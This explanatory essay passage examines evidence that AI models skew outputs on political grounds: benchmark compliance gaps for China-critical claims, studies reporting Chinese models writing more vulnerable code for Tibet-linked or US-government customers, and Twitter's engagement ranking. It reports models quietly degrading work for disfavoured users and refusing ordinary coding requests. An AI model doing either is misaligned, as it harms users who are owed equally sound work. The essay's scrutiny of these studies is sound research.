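Checkable claims allow a stronger test. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help to spread claims in influence campaigns. It includes 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China. If the target is to refuse falsehoods, the benchmark weight of criticising China is zero, so the gap is good evidence that the model gives it excess weight. The evidence would be less clear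 if the target were to avoid all political campaigning.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from other models' on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics but not on 100 about US politics. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference on the Chinese topics, so an audit of one deployment may not apply to another. The benchmark was the answers of other, mostly Western models, and the paper notes that a different benchmark could change the result.

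### Political triggers and insecure code

It is clearer how much a political signal should affect an output when the task has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, adding phrases about who the code was for to the model's instructions. Without these phrases, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it is 43%.

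The experiment's 30,250 runs were spread over 121 configurations, so each had only 250. If the baseline also comes from 250 runs, the difference of 8.2 points has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so one would expect three or four in 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike describes no correction for multiple comparisons, and the Tibet result would not be statistically significant after a strict one.

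CrowdStrike reported that several politically sensitive phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, made the code significantly less secure. A consistent pattern among phrases chosen in advance would be much better evidence than the largest single figure. A simple way to test for such a pattern would be to pool all the configurations that mention Tibet and compare them with all those that name a neutral place.

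The measurement was also imperfect, because the language model used to classify code as vulnerable was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had also scored. Errors unrelated to the political phrases would make a real difference look smaller, but the model could also have been more likely to label code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet.

R1's refusals are stronger evidence of dependence. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the task in detail in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's filters, so the behaviour must come from the model itself. The refusals also complicate comparisons of code quality, because the requests R1 answered may differ from those it refused.

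At least one attempt to replicate the difference in security failed, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Two trigger phrases had no noticeable effect in any of four approaches, which included standard coding problems and an automated check for known flaws. But the direct replication used only 20 tasks with five runs each, and a test of that size would find a significant difference less than a third of the time if the true rates were those CrowdStrike reported. The baseline was also very different, with about 85% of the code rated vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The failure therefore lowers confidence in CrowdStrike's result only slightly.

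Two other companies have since reported similar effects. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and one of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not show this change. The main report (Booz Allen, 2026) gives a total of more than 2,800 trials, but these were spread over five models and many combinations of task and user.

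Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes a narrower test by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the named customer. It then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits, which avoided relying on an unreliable judge. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, but with 190 apps per customer, the difference is still uncertain. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, for example, the increase would be 9.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten.

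The gap disappeared after Hirundo edited the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That suggests a link between political training and insecure code, though a small sample can't show that the gap is zero.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen works for the US government, and Hirundo offers the edited model. Independent replication therefore matters more than usual, though a commercial interest doesn't make the findings false. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net, found no third-party replication of Hirundo's results as of November 1, 2026.

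If the effect is real, the models give excess weight to a customer's location or politics, since neither is a reason to write less secure code. That wouldn't show that the models aim to sabotage China's opponents. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the party's values taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this made its work worse in general. An unusual or alarming context might also distract a model from the task. CrowdStrike's list of phrases included "run by the Islamic State", so comparing that phrase's effect with that of the Chinese triggers could help to separate the two explanations.

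One of CrowdStrike's examples also fits poorly with sabotage. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote severely flawed code that was not even valid PHP, the language it was using. A saboteur would want the code to run, because nobody can exploit a program that doesn't work. Better evidence of sabotage would be code that passed every ordinary test but contained a hidden flaw, repeatedly and only for the disfavoured customers.

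### Engagement and what users say they want

The objective of a social media feed can be easier to establish, because a company may publish it. In March 2023, Twitter released much of the code that ranks posts. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, and the ranking score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In the published version, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

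Suppose a calm post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while an angry one has a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting only these reactions, with likes weighted at 0.5 and replies at 13.5, the calm post scores 0.052 and the angry one 0.15. The angry post ranks higher although fewer people like it.

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. About 800 users rated posts from their personalised feed and from a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. For hostility towards the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. Users said the selected posts made them feel worse about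 their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

The evidence for optimisation is much stronger here than for any of the language models, because the published code shows that the system optimises engagement. It predicts engagement for many candidate posts and favours those with the highest scores. For anger, the study establishes only a correlation, since angry posts may rise because they attract replies. If an auditor rewrote a post in a calmer tone and its predicted engagement stayed the same, its ranking wouldn't change.

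Whether engagement is a proxy depends on the target. It was an imperfect proxy for user satisfaction, at least for political posts, but it was much closer to the real aim if Twitter wanted to sell advertising, as spending was for health systems that wanted to save money.

Stated preferences are not a perfect benchmark either, because people may report what they think they ought to want. Milli and colleagues also found that a feed ranked by users' stated preferences contained less anger and hostility, but may have reinforced echo chambers by showing people more content from their own side. A company that switched to this ranking would be replacing one proxy with another and would have to decide how much exposure to opposing views its users should get.
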